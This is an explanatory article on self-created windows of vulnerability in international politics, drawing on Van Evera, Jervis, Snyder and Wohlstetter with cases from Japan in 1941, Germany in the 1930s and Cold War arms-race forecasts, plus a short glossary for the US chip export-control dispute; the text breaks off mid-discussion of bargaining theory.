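# Self-created windows of vulnerability: when a state's own policies provoke the rival buildup it fears

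## Windows, preventive war and the question of who opened the window

A window of vulnerability is a period in which a state's ability to defend itself is declining, or is about to decline, relative to a rival. Leaders who think they are in one tend to argue for quickly arming, finding allies, cutting off the rival's supplies or going to war, because they expect to face a stronger opponent later. In the 1980s, scholars of international politics began to discuss such windows as a cause of war. There is a separate dispute about where the windows come from. In some cases, the rival's growing strength seems to be a response to the worried state's own earlier policy. The window is self-created if, without that policy, it would have been absent, smaller or later. In other cases, the buildup only looks like a response, since rivals also build for reasons of their own.

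On 3 September 1941 Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the Japanese naval staff, argued that Japan had a chance of winning a war if it fought at once. "We are getting weaker," he said, while "the enemy is getting stronger." By November the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, feared that Japan "would become a third-class nation after two or three years" of sitting still. He cited the American embargo, under which Japan would soon run out of oil, and the expansion of the American fleet. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argues in *Causes of War* (1999) that this expansion was a belated response to a major buildup that the Japanese navy had secretly begun in 1937. On this account, Japan's own shipbuilding had provoked the American expansion that its leaders cited as proof that time was short.

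Van Evera calls the American naval programme a response to Japan but does not estimate how many of the ships the United States would have built anyway. American building began in earnest only after the fall of France in 1940, and Germany's victory gave Washington a strong reason to build warships whatever Japan did. It therefore remains unclear how far Japan provoked the buildup. Either way, Japan created part of the window itself, because its head start gave it the brief naval superiority in the Pacific in 1941–42 that it stood to lose.

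### Kinds of window

The term dates from the 1970s, and Van Evera repeats an attribution to James Wade, a US Defense Department official. Van Evera always applies "window" to the declining side. A window of opportunity is a period in which a state's ability to gain by force or pressure is fading, and a window of vulnerability is one in which its ability to defend itself is fading. Cold War writers used the terms more loosely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* describes Western analysts who restated the West's supposed vulnerability in the 1980s as a Soviet window of opportunity, which assigns the opportunity to the rising side.

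A state can face a window of opportunity and a window of vulnerability at once, as Japan did in 1941, when it expected to fall from the height of its power to helplessness. The United States in the early 1950s had only a window of opportunity. It more than tripled its defence spending, from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954, and gained a lead over the Soviet Union that was bound to shrink. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered to his secretary of state whether duty to future generations required starting a war at the best available moment. Van Evera argues that he did not start one because American superiority would fade only to parity, which made waiting tolerable, and because a war looked expensive.

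Van Evera also sorts windows by length and by origin. Long-term windows come from slow trends, such as unequal economic growth or an arms programme that runs for years, and short-term ones come from quick acts such as mobilisation. In 1914 Germany had a long-term window of about three years, because a Russian arms programme was due to finish in 1917, and a short-term window of several weeks, because it could mobilise a month faster than Russia. Internal windows arise from changes in a state's forces or economy, and external windows arise from diplomacy, as when Israel in 1956 had a rare chance to fight Egypt with Britain and France as allies. A worried state can create either kind, since an arms programme may prompt a rival to build warships and an alliance may push two rivals to align with each other.

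A rival's growth does not always open a window. Suppose a rival with half a state's forces comes to have twice as many. If an attacker can conquer with less than a two-to-one advantage, the state could have conquered the rival before the shift and could be conquered by it afterward. If an attacker needs three to one, neither side could conquer the other before or after. Counts of ships or missiles are therefore of little use without an assessment of what the rival could do with them.

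### Preventive and preemptive war

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be relatively weaker later. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), sums up the reasoning as "better now than later" and treats the particular quarrel as secondary to the shift in power. In December 1912, General Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the Kaiser that war was inevitable, "the sooner, the better", according to *The War Council December 1912* in German History in Documents and Images. He explained that Germany was short of money and that its opponents could out-arm it.

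A state starts a preemptive war out of a different fear, that the enemy is about to strike and that whoever strikes first will gain by it. Van Evera distinguishes preemptive from preventive war by who has the incentive to attack. A first-move advantage gives both states that incentive, whereas decline gives it only to the weakening state, which wants war early while the rising state wants to put it off. Some scholars instead distinguish the two by time, calling an attack preemptive if it forestalls an immediate threat and preventive if the threat is more remote. Van Evera objects that this hides the cause of the attack and so confuses the choice of remedy. Better warning can calm a state that fears a surprise attack, but it would not have eased Moltke's worry about budgets.

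A state may start a war both to gain the advantage of striking first and to act before its rival grows stronger. Before Israel attacked Egypt in June 1967, Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, argued that the first shot would decide which side suffered more, and Israel destroyed 254 of Egypt's 385 combat aircraft on the first day. But Arab armies were also gathering on Israel's borders, a buildup that would in time have doubled Arab strength, and Israeli officers estimated that each day of waiting would add two hundred casualties.

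Declining states often do not fight. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and Washington did not go to war to stop the Soviet Union or China from acquiring nuclear weapons. Levy lists other ways to resist decline, among them covert action, more arms, new allies and economic revival. His earlier paper, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), ties the strength of the motive for preventive war to how fast leaders expect their state to decline, how far behind they expect it to end up, and how probable they think a later war is. These expectations are largely forecasts about the rival, whose future strength may depend on what the declining state does next.

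In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. The others may then arm or seek allies, which can leave the first state no safer than before. Van Evera cites fellow political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that states chronically underestimate the threat they pose to others, so a government in this position is likely to attribute its rival's buildup to ambition.

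Research on preventive war has paid little attention to whether a state's own policies provoked the buildup it fears. Levy observed in 2011 that most case studies focus on the state that strikes and neglect its rising adversary's perspective. He added that nobody had yet investigated when preventive strikes lead other states to arm.

### What the rival would have built anyway

Judging whether a window is self-created requires comparing what the rival built with what it would have built if the worried state had never adopted the policy (its counterfactual path). The policy can cause a buildup that would not otherwise have happened, or it can speed up, slow or leave unchanged one that was already coming. The following invented figures describe a state that passes a naval law and a rival that ends up with ten battleships.

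| Effect of the law | Rival's fleet without the law | Rival's fleet with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Creates the buildup | No battleships | Ten after ten years |
| Hastens it | Ten after ten years | Ten after six years |
| Leaves it unchanged | Ten after ten years | Ten after ten years |
| Slows it | Ten after ten years | Ten after fourteen years |

In every row the rival lays down battleships after the law passes. Newspaper readers would see the same sequence each time, even in the last row, where the law worked as intended. Under Van Evera's rule for weighing evidence, a fact strongly supports a theory only if competing theories do not predict it. A buildup that follows a state's policy is expected both if the policy provoked the rival and if the rival was going to build regardless, so it gives little support to either view.

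The order of events can also mislead in other ways. Two states may both arm because they are already enemies. Van Evera's 2018 lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, raise the same doubt about whether arms races cause war, since mutual hostility may produce both. Weapons also take years to develop, so judging by the date they appear can lead to blaming the wrong decision. The Soviet Union first deployed a ballistic missile with several independently aimed warheads in 1974, but Pavel Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, uses Soviet archival papers to date the start of work on that generation of missiles to 1969 and 1970. An American decision of 1972 cannot have started that work, though it might have changed how many missiles the Soviet Union built. A rival that expects a policy may also start building before it takes effect, so a buildup that comes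 first can still be a response.

Historians have to infer what the rival would have built without the policy. The most useful evidence is a plan or budget that the rival had approved before the policy began. If the buildup then follows that plan to the year, the policy probably changed little. Records of private deliberation are better evidence than speeches, because a government that wants money for a fleet has reason to blame foreigners whether or not they prompted the buildup. If the rival builds just as hard in a field that the policy did not touch, it is probably following its own plans.

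When judging whether something caused a war, Van Evera also asks whether enough other causes were present to bring the war about anyway. If they were, the suspected cause gets little or no blame. The same test applies to buildups. For the American fleet of 1941, the question is whether the United States would have built it after France fell even without a Japanese buildup to answer.

Even if a policy provokes a rival's buildup, it may not create a window of vulnerability, because it usually strengthens the state that adopts it as well. Let *a* be the strength the policy has added to that state by a given date, and *b* the strength it has added to the rival. The state has lost ground through its policy only if *b* is larger than *a*. If a naval law yields twelve ships and provokes the rival to build eight, the state has still gained four ships on its rival. Both quantities change over time,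 so any judgement about whether a policy created a window has to specify a date. The state's own ships arrive before the rival's response, so *a* may exceed *b* for some years and then fall below it. If the American programme was a response to Japan, the Pacific balance followed this pattern, with Japan ahead in 1941–42 and American building set to erase its lead by 1944. A policy of denial, which cuts a rival off from a good or technology to keep it weaker, should make *b* negative at first, and the dispute is then about whether and when *b* turns positive.

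Whether a window is real is a separate question from who opened it. Van Evera's lecture notes describe windows as "common in perception, rare in reality", and the American alarm of the late 1970s and early 1980s is an example. In 1981 US intelligence reported that Soviet missiles, with two warheads aimed at each silo, would probably destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman missiles, the core of America's land-based force. Podvig calculates from Soviet figures on accuracy and explosive power that the Soviet force barely reached that capability in 1991.

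Japan's window was large by Van Evera's reckoning, but still too small to make attacking a country with ten times its industrial power worthwhile. The American ships were coming regardless of who had prompted them. If Japan had, that counts against its decision of 1937, but Tojo could not cancel them in 1941, and an offer to stop building might have come too late. The origin of a window still matters for the next decision, because a government whose last arms buildup produced its present danger has reason to doubt that another will remove it.

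### Terms for the chip case

The most recent dispute of this kind concerns the limits the United States has placed since 2022 on China's access to advanced chips, and following it requires some technical terms. An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the calculations that AI models need. Compute is the processing power available for training and running those models, and it depends on the number and quality of the accelerators a country can use. Manufacturers call each generation of chipmaking technology a process node and label it in nanometres, such as 7 or 5. A smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area, though it no longer measures any one part of the chip. Lithography is the step that prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines that use it. A factory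 without them can still print small features by exposing the same layer several times on older machines, but this costs more and usually produces more defective chips. Chipmaking equipment includes lithography machines and the tools that deposit, etch and inspect a chip's layers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that feeds data to an accelerator fast enough that it does not sit idle. A country that can manufacture the processors but cannot get this memory will still be short of working accelerators.

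## The argument that states often open their own windows

The argument starts with a government that has an ordinary reason to act, such as fear of attack or a desire for territory or influence. It builds ships, signs an alliance or stops selling something that its rival needs. The rival's officials can see the policy but not the motive behind it, so they prepare for the possibility that it is hostile. Their response takes time, since they must notice the policy, agree on a reply, find the money and build. Until then, the first government has a lead. That lead shrinks when the rival responds, and the response may be larger than the policy that prompted it because the rival has a bigger economy or more allies. By then, the first government's officials may not be the ones who ordered the original policy, and they see a hostile country arming fast. They conclude that their position will get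 worse, and some of them propose to act while they still can.

Everyone involved can be acting sensibly. The eventual decline is real, so more accurate figures would not calm the officials who fear it. These officials are also likely to propose more of the kind of policy that caused the decline, such as a still larger fleet or a tighter embargo.

No single writer makes this whole argument. Van Evera explains most of the mechanics in the chapter on windows in *Causes of War*. He holds that anything that changes the relative strength of states can open a window, and that an arms race will do so unless the two sides race "in perfect synchrony". Secrecy also opens windows, because states with poor intelligence are slow to respond to each other. Realignments shift the balance between coalitions, and a war can draw a state's forces to one border and leave another empty. But the chapter contains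 no hypothesis of self-created windows, and its claim about arms races does not specify which state started the race or which one ends up afraid.

Two other passages come closer to this argument. In *The Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) writes that Russian and French mobilisation in July 1914 spurred Germany and Austria to mobilise, "opening windows which helped cause war". One of these windows was Germany's brief lead over the slower Russian army. In his book's chapter on first strikes, he calls surprise attacks "self-encircling" because the attacker brands itself the aggressor and pushes neutral states to align against it. The broader claim, that states often produce the decline they fear and then overlook their own part in it, is a reconstruction. It combines his account of windows with work by the political scientists Robert Jervis and Jack Snyder on how states misread and provoke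 each other.

### Arms: the effect of a delayed answer

Suppose a state and its rival have ten battleships each, and neither plans to build more. The state then passes a naval law that adds two ships a year. The rival does nothing for three years and after that adds four ships a year.

| Years since the law | State's ships | Rival's ships | State's ships for each rival ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
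| 2 | 14 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 16 | 10 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 18 | 14 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 20 | 18 | 1.11 |
| 6 | 22 | 22 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 24 | 26 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 30 | 38 | 0.79 |

The state starts to lose its lead in year 3, and from year 6 it falls below the position it held before the law. In year 5 its admirals could truthfully report that they were still ahead but would be behind within two years.

The crossing point depends on *g*, the number of ships the state adds each year; *h*, the number the rival adds each year once it responds; and *L*, the delay in years before it responds. After *t* years the law has added *gt* ships to the state's fleet and *h*(*t* − *L*) to the rival's. These additions are equal when *t* = *hL*/(*h* − *g*), which here is 4 × 3 / (4 − 2), or six years. If the rival builds no faster than the state, it never catches up. A rival that also added two ships a year would always stay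 six ships behind. The ratio would still fall from 1.60 towards 1 as both fleets grew, so the admirals would still have reason to worry about a fading advantage. Delay alone is therefore enough to make the ratio peak and then decline, but the state ends up worse off than it began only if the rival builds faster than it does.

A longer delay raises the peak of the state's lead and makes its fall steeper. With a delay of five years instead of three, the state would reach a two-to-one lead before the rival laid down a ship, and it would lose more of that lead in the first year of the response. Secrecy matters so much in Van Evera's account because a government that hides its buildup gets a larger advantage and then a more alarming decline.

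The rival may build faster because it is richer, but Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that secrecy and fear of attack can also drive a buildup. Governments that cannot see each other's forces plan for the worst case because they would rather waste money than risk a fatal shortfall. Tight secrecy leaves only the armed services able to assess threats, which they tend to exaggerate. He describes the result as "action-overreaction-overreaction". States also infer aggressive intent from a neighbour's offensive weapons and arm in anticipation of an attack. He expects these effects to be strongest where conquest is easy or leaders believe it is.

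The invented example assumes that the rival would have built nothing without the law. Suppose instead that it had always planned to add three ships a year from the end of year 3. Without the law, the state would have had ten ships to the rival's 22 in year 7, compared with 24 to 26 under the law. The law would therefore have improved the state's position that year rather than weakened it, even though the fleets in the table are the same under either assumption.

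### German rearmament, 1933–39

Military spending in the 1930s followed the same curve, at least through the peak and the start of the decline. By Van Evera's figures, Britain and France together outspent Germany by about six to one in 1930 and two to one in 1933. Germany overtook their combined spending in 1935 and outspent them by roughly two to one in 1937 and 1938. Britain and France were closing the gap in 1939. Most of these ratios average two differing sets of estimates, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single number.

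Annual spending is also only a rough guide to military strength, which depends on what a state has accumulated. From March 1933 to March 1939, Germany spent about 50 per cent more on arms than Britain and France together, and by 1939 it had a corresponding advantage in equipment. Britain also increased its defence spending, from 3 to 8 per cent of national income between 1933 and 1938, but Germany's rose from 3 to 17 per cent of national product.

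Hitler deliberately lengthened the delay. He assured Europe in 1933 and 1935 that Germany wanted peace, and Goebbels, his propaganda minister, later said that Germany had "got through the danger zone" by keeping its opponents guessing. British intelligence also underestimated the German arms effort. But Germany's lead could not last once Britain and France turned their industry to war. In 1929 they had produced 17 per cent of the world's manufactures, against Germany's 11.1 per cent. In late 1937 Hitler was already arguing for an aggressive policy, largely because German superiority would fade. In August 1939 he told his generals that the moment was "more favorable than in two or three years' time", and that the alternative to striking was "certain annihilation sooner or later".

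The German case is good evidence for the lag mechanism, because although Japan and Italy also worried London, it is hard to imagine British and French rearmament on that scale without Germany's. But it is poor evidence that frightened states open windows by mistake, since Hitler wanted land in the East and expected to fight for it. Britain and France thought his intentions were less dangerous than they were, and for several years they reacted too little.

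Counting only Britain and France, their rearmament did not leave Germany worse off than it had been before its own buildup. Their industrial advantage of about 1.5 to one was smaller than the spending advantage they had held in either 1930 or 1933. Germany could not keep the relative strength it had gained, and Hitler described losing it as annihilation. That forecast would have been realistic only if other great powers had joined Britain and France against Germany.

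Some of the dangers Hitler cited were more directly self-created, because they would arise only if Germany attacked someone else. In August 1939 he argued that Germany had to attack Poland because Poland would strike if Germany ever moved against France. That November he argued that Germany had to defeat France because France would strike once Germany was fighting the Soviet Union. American rearmament after Germany defeated France may have fed another fear. By 1941 Hitler expected the United States to enter the European war by 1942 at the latest, and he wanted to finish off the Soviet Union first. But he also wanted to exploit an opportunity that Germany had not created, the weakness of the Red Army after Stalin's purges killed roughly half its officers.

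### Alliances

A state that seeks allies can weaken its own position even if nobody builds a weapon. Imagine a state with a strength of 100 and two neighbours with 80 and 60, which distrust each other too much to cooperate. The state signs a treaty with a partner whose strength is 20. The treaty frightens the neighbours into settling their differences and allying, so the state, once stronger than either of them, now has 120 against their 140. A rival alliance can be a very large response because it adds a whole country's strength at once. It can also form suddenly, although the new allies may need years to coordinate their plans.

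In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Snyder argues that great powers have repeatedly expanded in the name of security and provoked coalitions that left them less secure, an outcome he calls self-encirclement. He attributes it mainly to domestic politics. One group wants a navy, another wants colonies and a third wants a larger army. Each backs the others' programmes in return for support for its own, so the government adopts all of them and antagonises several foreign powers at once. The resulting policy may be more aggressive than any of the groups wanted.

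The alliance may also bring new quarrels. Van Evera argues that when conquest seems easy, an insecure state cannot risk losing an ally, so it must support even one that brings war on itself. The ally knows this and takes more risks. Outsiders then have reason to treat a nominally defensive treaty as offensive.

Leaders who expect other countries to join the stronger side will miss all this, because they assume each gain in strength will attract allies. Van Evera attributes this belief to many Germans before 1914. Whether it is wrong depends on the neighbours. A weak country with no one to protect it may give in, in which case the alliance has worked. The argument for self-created windows holds only if the neighbours can combine and fear the state more than they fear each other.

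### Denial

Van Evera does not list embargoes among the causes of windows, so this part of the argument is the furthest from his text. An embargo gives a state an immediate lead by weakening its rival. The rival had no reason to develop a substitute while buying abroad was cheaper, but now it does. Its factories, which would have chosen the better foreign product, have to buy the domestic one, and their orders pay for improving it. If the effort succeeds, the rival can make the good itself, and the state that imposed the embargo can no longer threaten to cut off the supply. Van Evera counts self-sufficiency in energy, food and raw materials among the things that make a country harder to conquer or strangle.

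Whether a rival can replace a good it has been denied depends heavily on the good. A country without oil cannot create deposits, although its government may find expensive ways to make fuel from something else. If the rival was already working on a substitute, denial may make that work more urgent but also cut off the foreign tools and parts it required. A state that denies a good therefore cannot be sure whether its rival will catch up later.

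Denial can also open a window for the target. After the American oil embargo of July 1941, Japan expected to grow weaker as its fuel ran out, so it attacked the United States while it still had some. A successful embargo can therefore be dangerous soon after it begins, whereas the risk of a stronger, self-sufficient rival arises only if the embargo eventually fails. Van Evera adds that fear of blockade helped drive both Germany and Japan to seek empires in the 1930s, so even the prospect of denial can provoke a response.

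### When a change in the numbers matters

By Van Evera's rule, even a swing from 1:2 to 2:1 opens no window if conquest takes 3:1. The invented naval race depends just as heavily on that threshold, if ships can stand for military strength in general. Suppose an attacker needs an advantage of 1.5:1. The state reaches it only in year 3, when it has 1.6 ships for each of the rival's. The rival reaches it in year 17, with 66 ships against 44. The state therefore has a brief early window of opportunity and a long wait before it is in danger of conquest. If an attacker needs 3:1, no window opens, because the rival's advantage approaches 2:1 and never reaches 3:1.

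In Van Evera's account, the threshold depends on weapons, geography, a government's popularity with its own people and the likelihood that neutral states will help a victim. He also observes that governments can lower it for both sides by how they position their forces. Between 1939 and 1941, Stalin moved most of the Red Army from strong defensive positions into newly seized territory further west. This left Soviet forces better placed to attack Germany but also much easier for Germany to attack. A state can make itself vulnerable this way even if its rival adds no forces.

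Leaders may also misjudge the threshold. Van Evera argues that Germany feared decline in 1914 because it exaggerated the power of the attack. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, denies that German leaders misjudged modern war, and if he is right, the case needs another explanation. But Van Evera's wider claim that false windows are far more common than real ones does not depend on Germany alone. He judges that many preventive wars, perhaps most, were disasters for the states that began them, including the French wars of 1792 and 1870 and the Confederate secession of 1861. Japan in 1904 and Israel in 1967 did better.

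A government may therefore provoke a real buildup by its rival and then rush to war because it exaggerates what the rival's new ships can do.

### Why governments overlook their own part

Jervis's spiral model, set out in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), explains how two states that want only to be safe can still drive each other into an arms race. Each state's leaders know they do not intend to attack and assume the other side knows it too. If the rival arms anyway, they conclude that it is not acting out of fear and must have aggressive plans. They arm in turn, and the rival's leaders reason the same way. Both states end up poorer and less secure, and each mistakes the other's buildup for proof of ambition.

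The delay in the rival's response makes this mistake easier to make. People can hardly miss the cause of a response that comes within weeks, but after five years ministers may have changed and new quarrels will have arisen that seem to explain it better. Admitting that the rival is responding also means admitting that the original policy has backfired, and few navies will volunteer that to the officials who set their budgets.

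In Snyder's less innocent explanation, politicians and armed services win support for expansion by describing the rival as implacable and the neighbours as easy to intimidate. Some of them later come to believe these claims, and those who do not may find that the public does. Either way, they can no longer describe the rival's buildup as a reply to their own. They might therefore be unable to change course even if they understood how they looked from abroad, whereas that understanding might be enough for the leaders Jervis describes.

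Van Evera's lecture notes contain indirect evidence for Jervis's spiral model. Strategists used to worry that two states might each attack because they feared the other was about to strike first for the same reason. Van Evera finds that this almost never happens, and he suggests that states "seldom see themselves as threats to others" and so do not expect others to fear them. Leaders might also hold back for other reasons, such as the losses a war would bring.

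States often forget that they opened the window themselves, but a state can remember doing so and still rush to war. The Russian general Nicholas Janushkevich later explained that Russia had mobilised early in 1914 because its leaders knew that Germany wanted war before Russia could complete its "big armaments programme". On his account, they understood that their own programme gave Germany a reason to attack. This understanding did not make them safer, because it persuaded them that war was inevitable and that they had better be ready first. Hitler also remembered who had begun the arms race of the 1930s.

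Jervis accepts that some arms races fit the deterrence model rather than the spiral model. In the deterrence model, an ambitious rival sees restraint as weakness, and only strength holds it back. Van Evera argues that a peaceful state's offensive weapons may deter an aggressor more than they provoke it under three conditions: the aggressor knows that its own conduct provoked the hostility it faces, it knows that the other state has no deep-seated aggressive aims, and it cannot destroy the weapons by force. He considers this combination rare. The first condition requires self-knowledge that, in Jervis's view, even well-meaning governments usually lack.

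### What Van Evera's tests establish

Van Evera tests whether windows make states more warlike by checking predictions about their behaviour. States that face large windows should more often consider attacking, distrust agreements and hurry their diplomacy, and increasingly so as the window widens. Their leaders should cite the shift in power as a reason, and the officials who see the largest window should press hardest for action. He looks for these signs in Japan in 1940–41, Germany from 1933 to 1945 and the United States from 1950 to 1954, and finds most of them. He omits the most direct test, whether wars cluster in the times and places where windows were largest, because collecting the data would take a massive effort.

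The German case is the most ambitious because it tests windows against a competing explanation, Hitler's ideology. Van Evera argues that this ideology, which pointed east towards the Soviet Union, does not predict the wars against France, the Low Countries, Britain and the United States, whereas the windows of 1939–41 do. The distinction is less clear than he suggests, because he also says that Hitler thought conflict with France inevitable and saw its defeat as a means to expansion elsewhere. The ideology therefore does lead, indirectly, to war with France. Hitler's statements about closing windows are questionable evidence too. Van Evera notes that Hitler used them to win over sceptical and potentially rebellious generals, which gave him a reason to make the window sound larger than he believed it was.

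American policy became tougher as the country armed. In 1950 and 1951 American planners intended a mild response if the Soviet Union attacked Berlin, but by 1952 they were planning for general war. Over the same years, the Soviet Union went from backing North Korea's invasion of the South to acting cautiously. The United States still did not start a preventive war, and Van Evera accepts that this shows the limits of his theory. He also cites scholars who doubt more of it, including A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler, who suggest that during a shift in power the rising state is more likely to start a war than the declining one.

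None of Van Evera's predictions concerns who opened the window, and a leader's remark that time is running out would support them whatever the cause. His cases support part of the argument for self-created windows. Japan, Germany and the United States each built up its forces first and so created much of the lead it later expected to lose. It is harder to establish whether each also provoked the decline of that lead. Germany largely did, and Japan may have in part. The United States probably did not, at least at first, because the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, before the American buildup began.

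The Soviet Union's experience in those years fits the argument better. After the invasion of South Korea, which American officials believed Stalin had ordered, US defence spending rose so fast that by 1952 it had nearly reached its 1954 level. NSC-68, a secret State Department study, had urged rearmament before the invasion, so spending might have risen somewhat anyway. But the war gave Washington a reason to pay for rearmament, and by 1952 the Soviet Union was relatively weak, partly because it had supported the attack.

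## The argument that rivals build for reasons of their own

Hitler did not rearm Germany in response to a British or French arms programme, and the slowness of the British and French response did not calm him. Many strategists consider this typical. They argue that a rival usually gains ground because it is pursuing its own ambitions, growing richer or carrying out plans it made long before, so a government that blamed itself and cut its forces would only fall behind sooner.

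### What restraint achieves

Jervis's deterrence model begins with a rival that wants something its neighbours have. Its leaders weigh what they could gain by force or threats against the resistance they expect. If a neighbour arms, they expect more resistance and may drop the idea. If the neighbour holds back to reassure them, they expect less, and they need no reassurance because they never feared it. They may also conclude that its government lacks nerve and raise their demands. Van Evera notes that declining states often refuse to make concessions for this reason, fearing that one will lead to the next.

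If the rival is arming out of fear, as in the spiral model, restraint may be the right policy. A government therefore needs to know why its rival is arming, but the rival's response to restraint is less useful evidence than it seems. An ambitious rival will keep building, but a frightened one may also keep building if it doubts the restraint will last, as may a rival that was following its own plan and paying little attention.

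The best-known statement that restraint fails came from Harold Brown, President Carter's secretary of defense, who told the House Budget Committee in 1979 that Soviet spending "has shown no response to U.S. restraint" and that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne 2021) takes this wording from the record of the hearing. A looser version, in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, ends with "When we cut, they built even more." In the hearing record, Brown claimed only that American cuts made no difference, which fits a Soviet Union following its own plan. In the looser version, the cuts encouraged the Soviet Union, as the deterrence model predicts.

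Brown also had a budget to defend. During his tenure the Carter administration reversed a decline in defence spending and began a buildup, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Secretary of Defense Harold Brown* (2017). And even if the Soviet Union built weapons every year, it might have built more in some years in response to US actions.

Trachtenberg and colleagues reviewed changes in American nuclear policy since the late 1960s and found "virtually no empirical evidence" that other countries return American restraint. They accept that American and Soviet programmes affected each other, but deny that the United States was the main cause of an arms race in any case they studied. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official and one of their interviewees, points out that the United States cut its land-based missiles to one warhead each and Moscow did not do the same. Many of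 the interviewees cited Brown's remark, so some of their testimony is less independent than it looks.

### Wohlstetter's figures

In the 1960s and 1970s, many American scientists, officials and journalists believed a more specific version of the spiral model, in which American planners overestimated what the Soviet Union would build, added a margin for safety and bought too many weapons, which led the Soviet Union to buy more in turn. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense for most of the 1960s, wrote that a strategic planner "must prepare for the worst plausible case". The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked this "action-reaction" account in "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" (1974) and in a 1976 essay that Zarate and Sokolski (2009) reprint in *Nuclear Heuristics*. He argued that people had repeated it for years without checking whether the forecasts were too high or whether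 American spending was rising.

Wohlstetter collected 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that secretaries of defense had given Congress since 1962, and compared them with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the forecast dates. Each forecast had a high and a low figure. The low figure never exceeded the true number, the midpoint exceeded it only twice, and even the high figure reached it only nine times. By 1964 the Air Force, which had a reputation for exaggeration, was also underestimating land-based missiles in its longer-range forecasts.

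Some analysts replied that the forecasts had improved over time. Wohlstetter answered with an invented forecaster who predicts every year that a rival will add 10 missile launchers, while the rival always adds 100. After nine years the rival has 900 launchers. The forecaster then predicts a total of 910, the actual total is 1,000, and he appears to be 91 per cent accurate. His error is still 90 launchers, as it was in the first year, but it is now small relative to the 900 that everyone can already count. Wohlstetter therefore compared only the launchers not yet built at the time of each forecast. On this measure, the forecasts of land-based missiles averaged about a third of what the Soviet Union went on to build, and they got worse over the years.

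His spending figures were just as hard to reconcile with the action-reaction account. American spending on strategic forces, meaning long-range nuclear weapons and the defences against them, fell from $32.6 billion in the 1952 fiscal year to $7.7 billion in 1976, both in 1976 dollars. These figures exclude shared costs such as intelligence and communications, but when Wohlstetter added those costs using a method the Brookings Institution used, the 1962 budget was still nearly double that of 1976. The number of offensive warheads rose by about half between 1958–60 and 1972, but their average explosive power fell by more than three-quarters. Wohlstetter thought it absurd to call this a race when the two countries were moving in opposite directions.

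The military historian Michael Howard, quoted in Zarate and Sokolski's volume, wrote that Wohlstetter "tore to pieces" the claim that fear of the United States dictated Soviet weapons policy. The figures show only that American officials were not exaggerating the Soviet buildup in the 1960s, not why the Soviet Union was building. American strategic spending was high from 1956 to 1962, and the number of Soviet missile silos rose by 380 in a single year in 1966–67. A delayed response to American spending would produce the same pattern, with that spending past its peak while the Soviet force was still growing. The American budget could also fall without making the force much less frightening, because the United States was retiring expensive bombers and overseas bases as it brought in missiles.

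The forecasts Wohlstetter studied also begin just after two large overestimates. *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (The Strategy Bridge, 2022) recounts that in 1955 American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, a force that never appeared. They then predicted a "missile gap" that did not appear either. Wohlstetter replied that in the missile-gap years American analysts had underestimated Soviet medium-range missiles by about as much as they overestimated long-range ones. He also suspected that embarrassment over the gap had made later forecasters too cautious. But the American buildup to which the Soviet Union might have been responding took place largely in the years of exaggerated forecasts, before his evidence starts.

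### Growth, interests and plans

A rival's buildup may result from economic growth rather than from anything the worried state did. An economy that grows by 7 per cent a year doubles in about ten years, and the military budget doubles with it if the government keeps spending the same share. The Confederate states seceded in 1861 partly because they feared that the North would outgrow them, and southern policy had not caused the North's growth. Van Evera observes that windows usually come from forces that diplomacy cannot control.

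Domestic interests can also drive a buildup. Armed services want weapons and arms manufacturers want orders, whether or not anyone threatens the country. Snyder's account of groups that trade support for each other's programmes applies to the rival as well as to the worried state. In practice, these interests are hard to separate from a response to foreign policy. If a naval law abroad gives the rival's admirals the argument they need to win money for ships they had wanted for years, both the law and the admirals' ambition are causes of the buildup.

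A rival may also have long-standing habits and plans of its own. The Strategy Bridge attributes the 1955 bomber forecast to analysts who assumed that the Soviet Union would arm as the United States had, although the Soviets had little experience of long-range bombing. Wohlstetter drew a similar lesson from the missile gap, when American analysts were preoccupied with weapons that could reach the United States while the Soviet Union was giving priority to weapons that could reach Europe.

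A rival can choose its own types of weapon and still respond to what others are doing. In *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982), Colin Gray agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but also described each superpower as "almost desperately attentive" to the other's arms programmes. Trachtenberg and colleagues quote the analyst Richard Foster, who found only a "vaguely discernible correlation" between changes in American and Soviet defence spending. The correlation could be weak because each followed its own plan, or because each responded after a delay of several years or answered bombers with air defences, so it cannot show whether they were reacting to each other.

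### Decline that nobody provoked

Bargaining theorists have shown that a shift in power can lead to war even if neither state provoked or misunderstood the other. They start by asking why states fight at all, a puzzle that Slantchev (2014) sets out in *National Security Strategy*. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to war. Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields an income of 100 over a decade. The stronger state has an 80 per cent chance of winning all of it in a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 80 − 10 = 70 to the stronger state and 20 − 10 = 10 to the weaker one. Any division that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 leaves both at least as well off as a war would.

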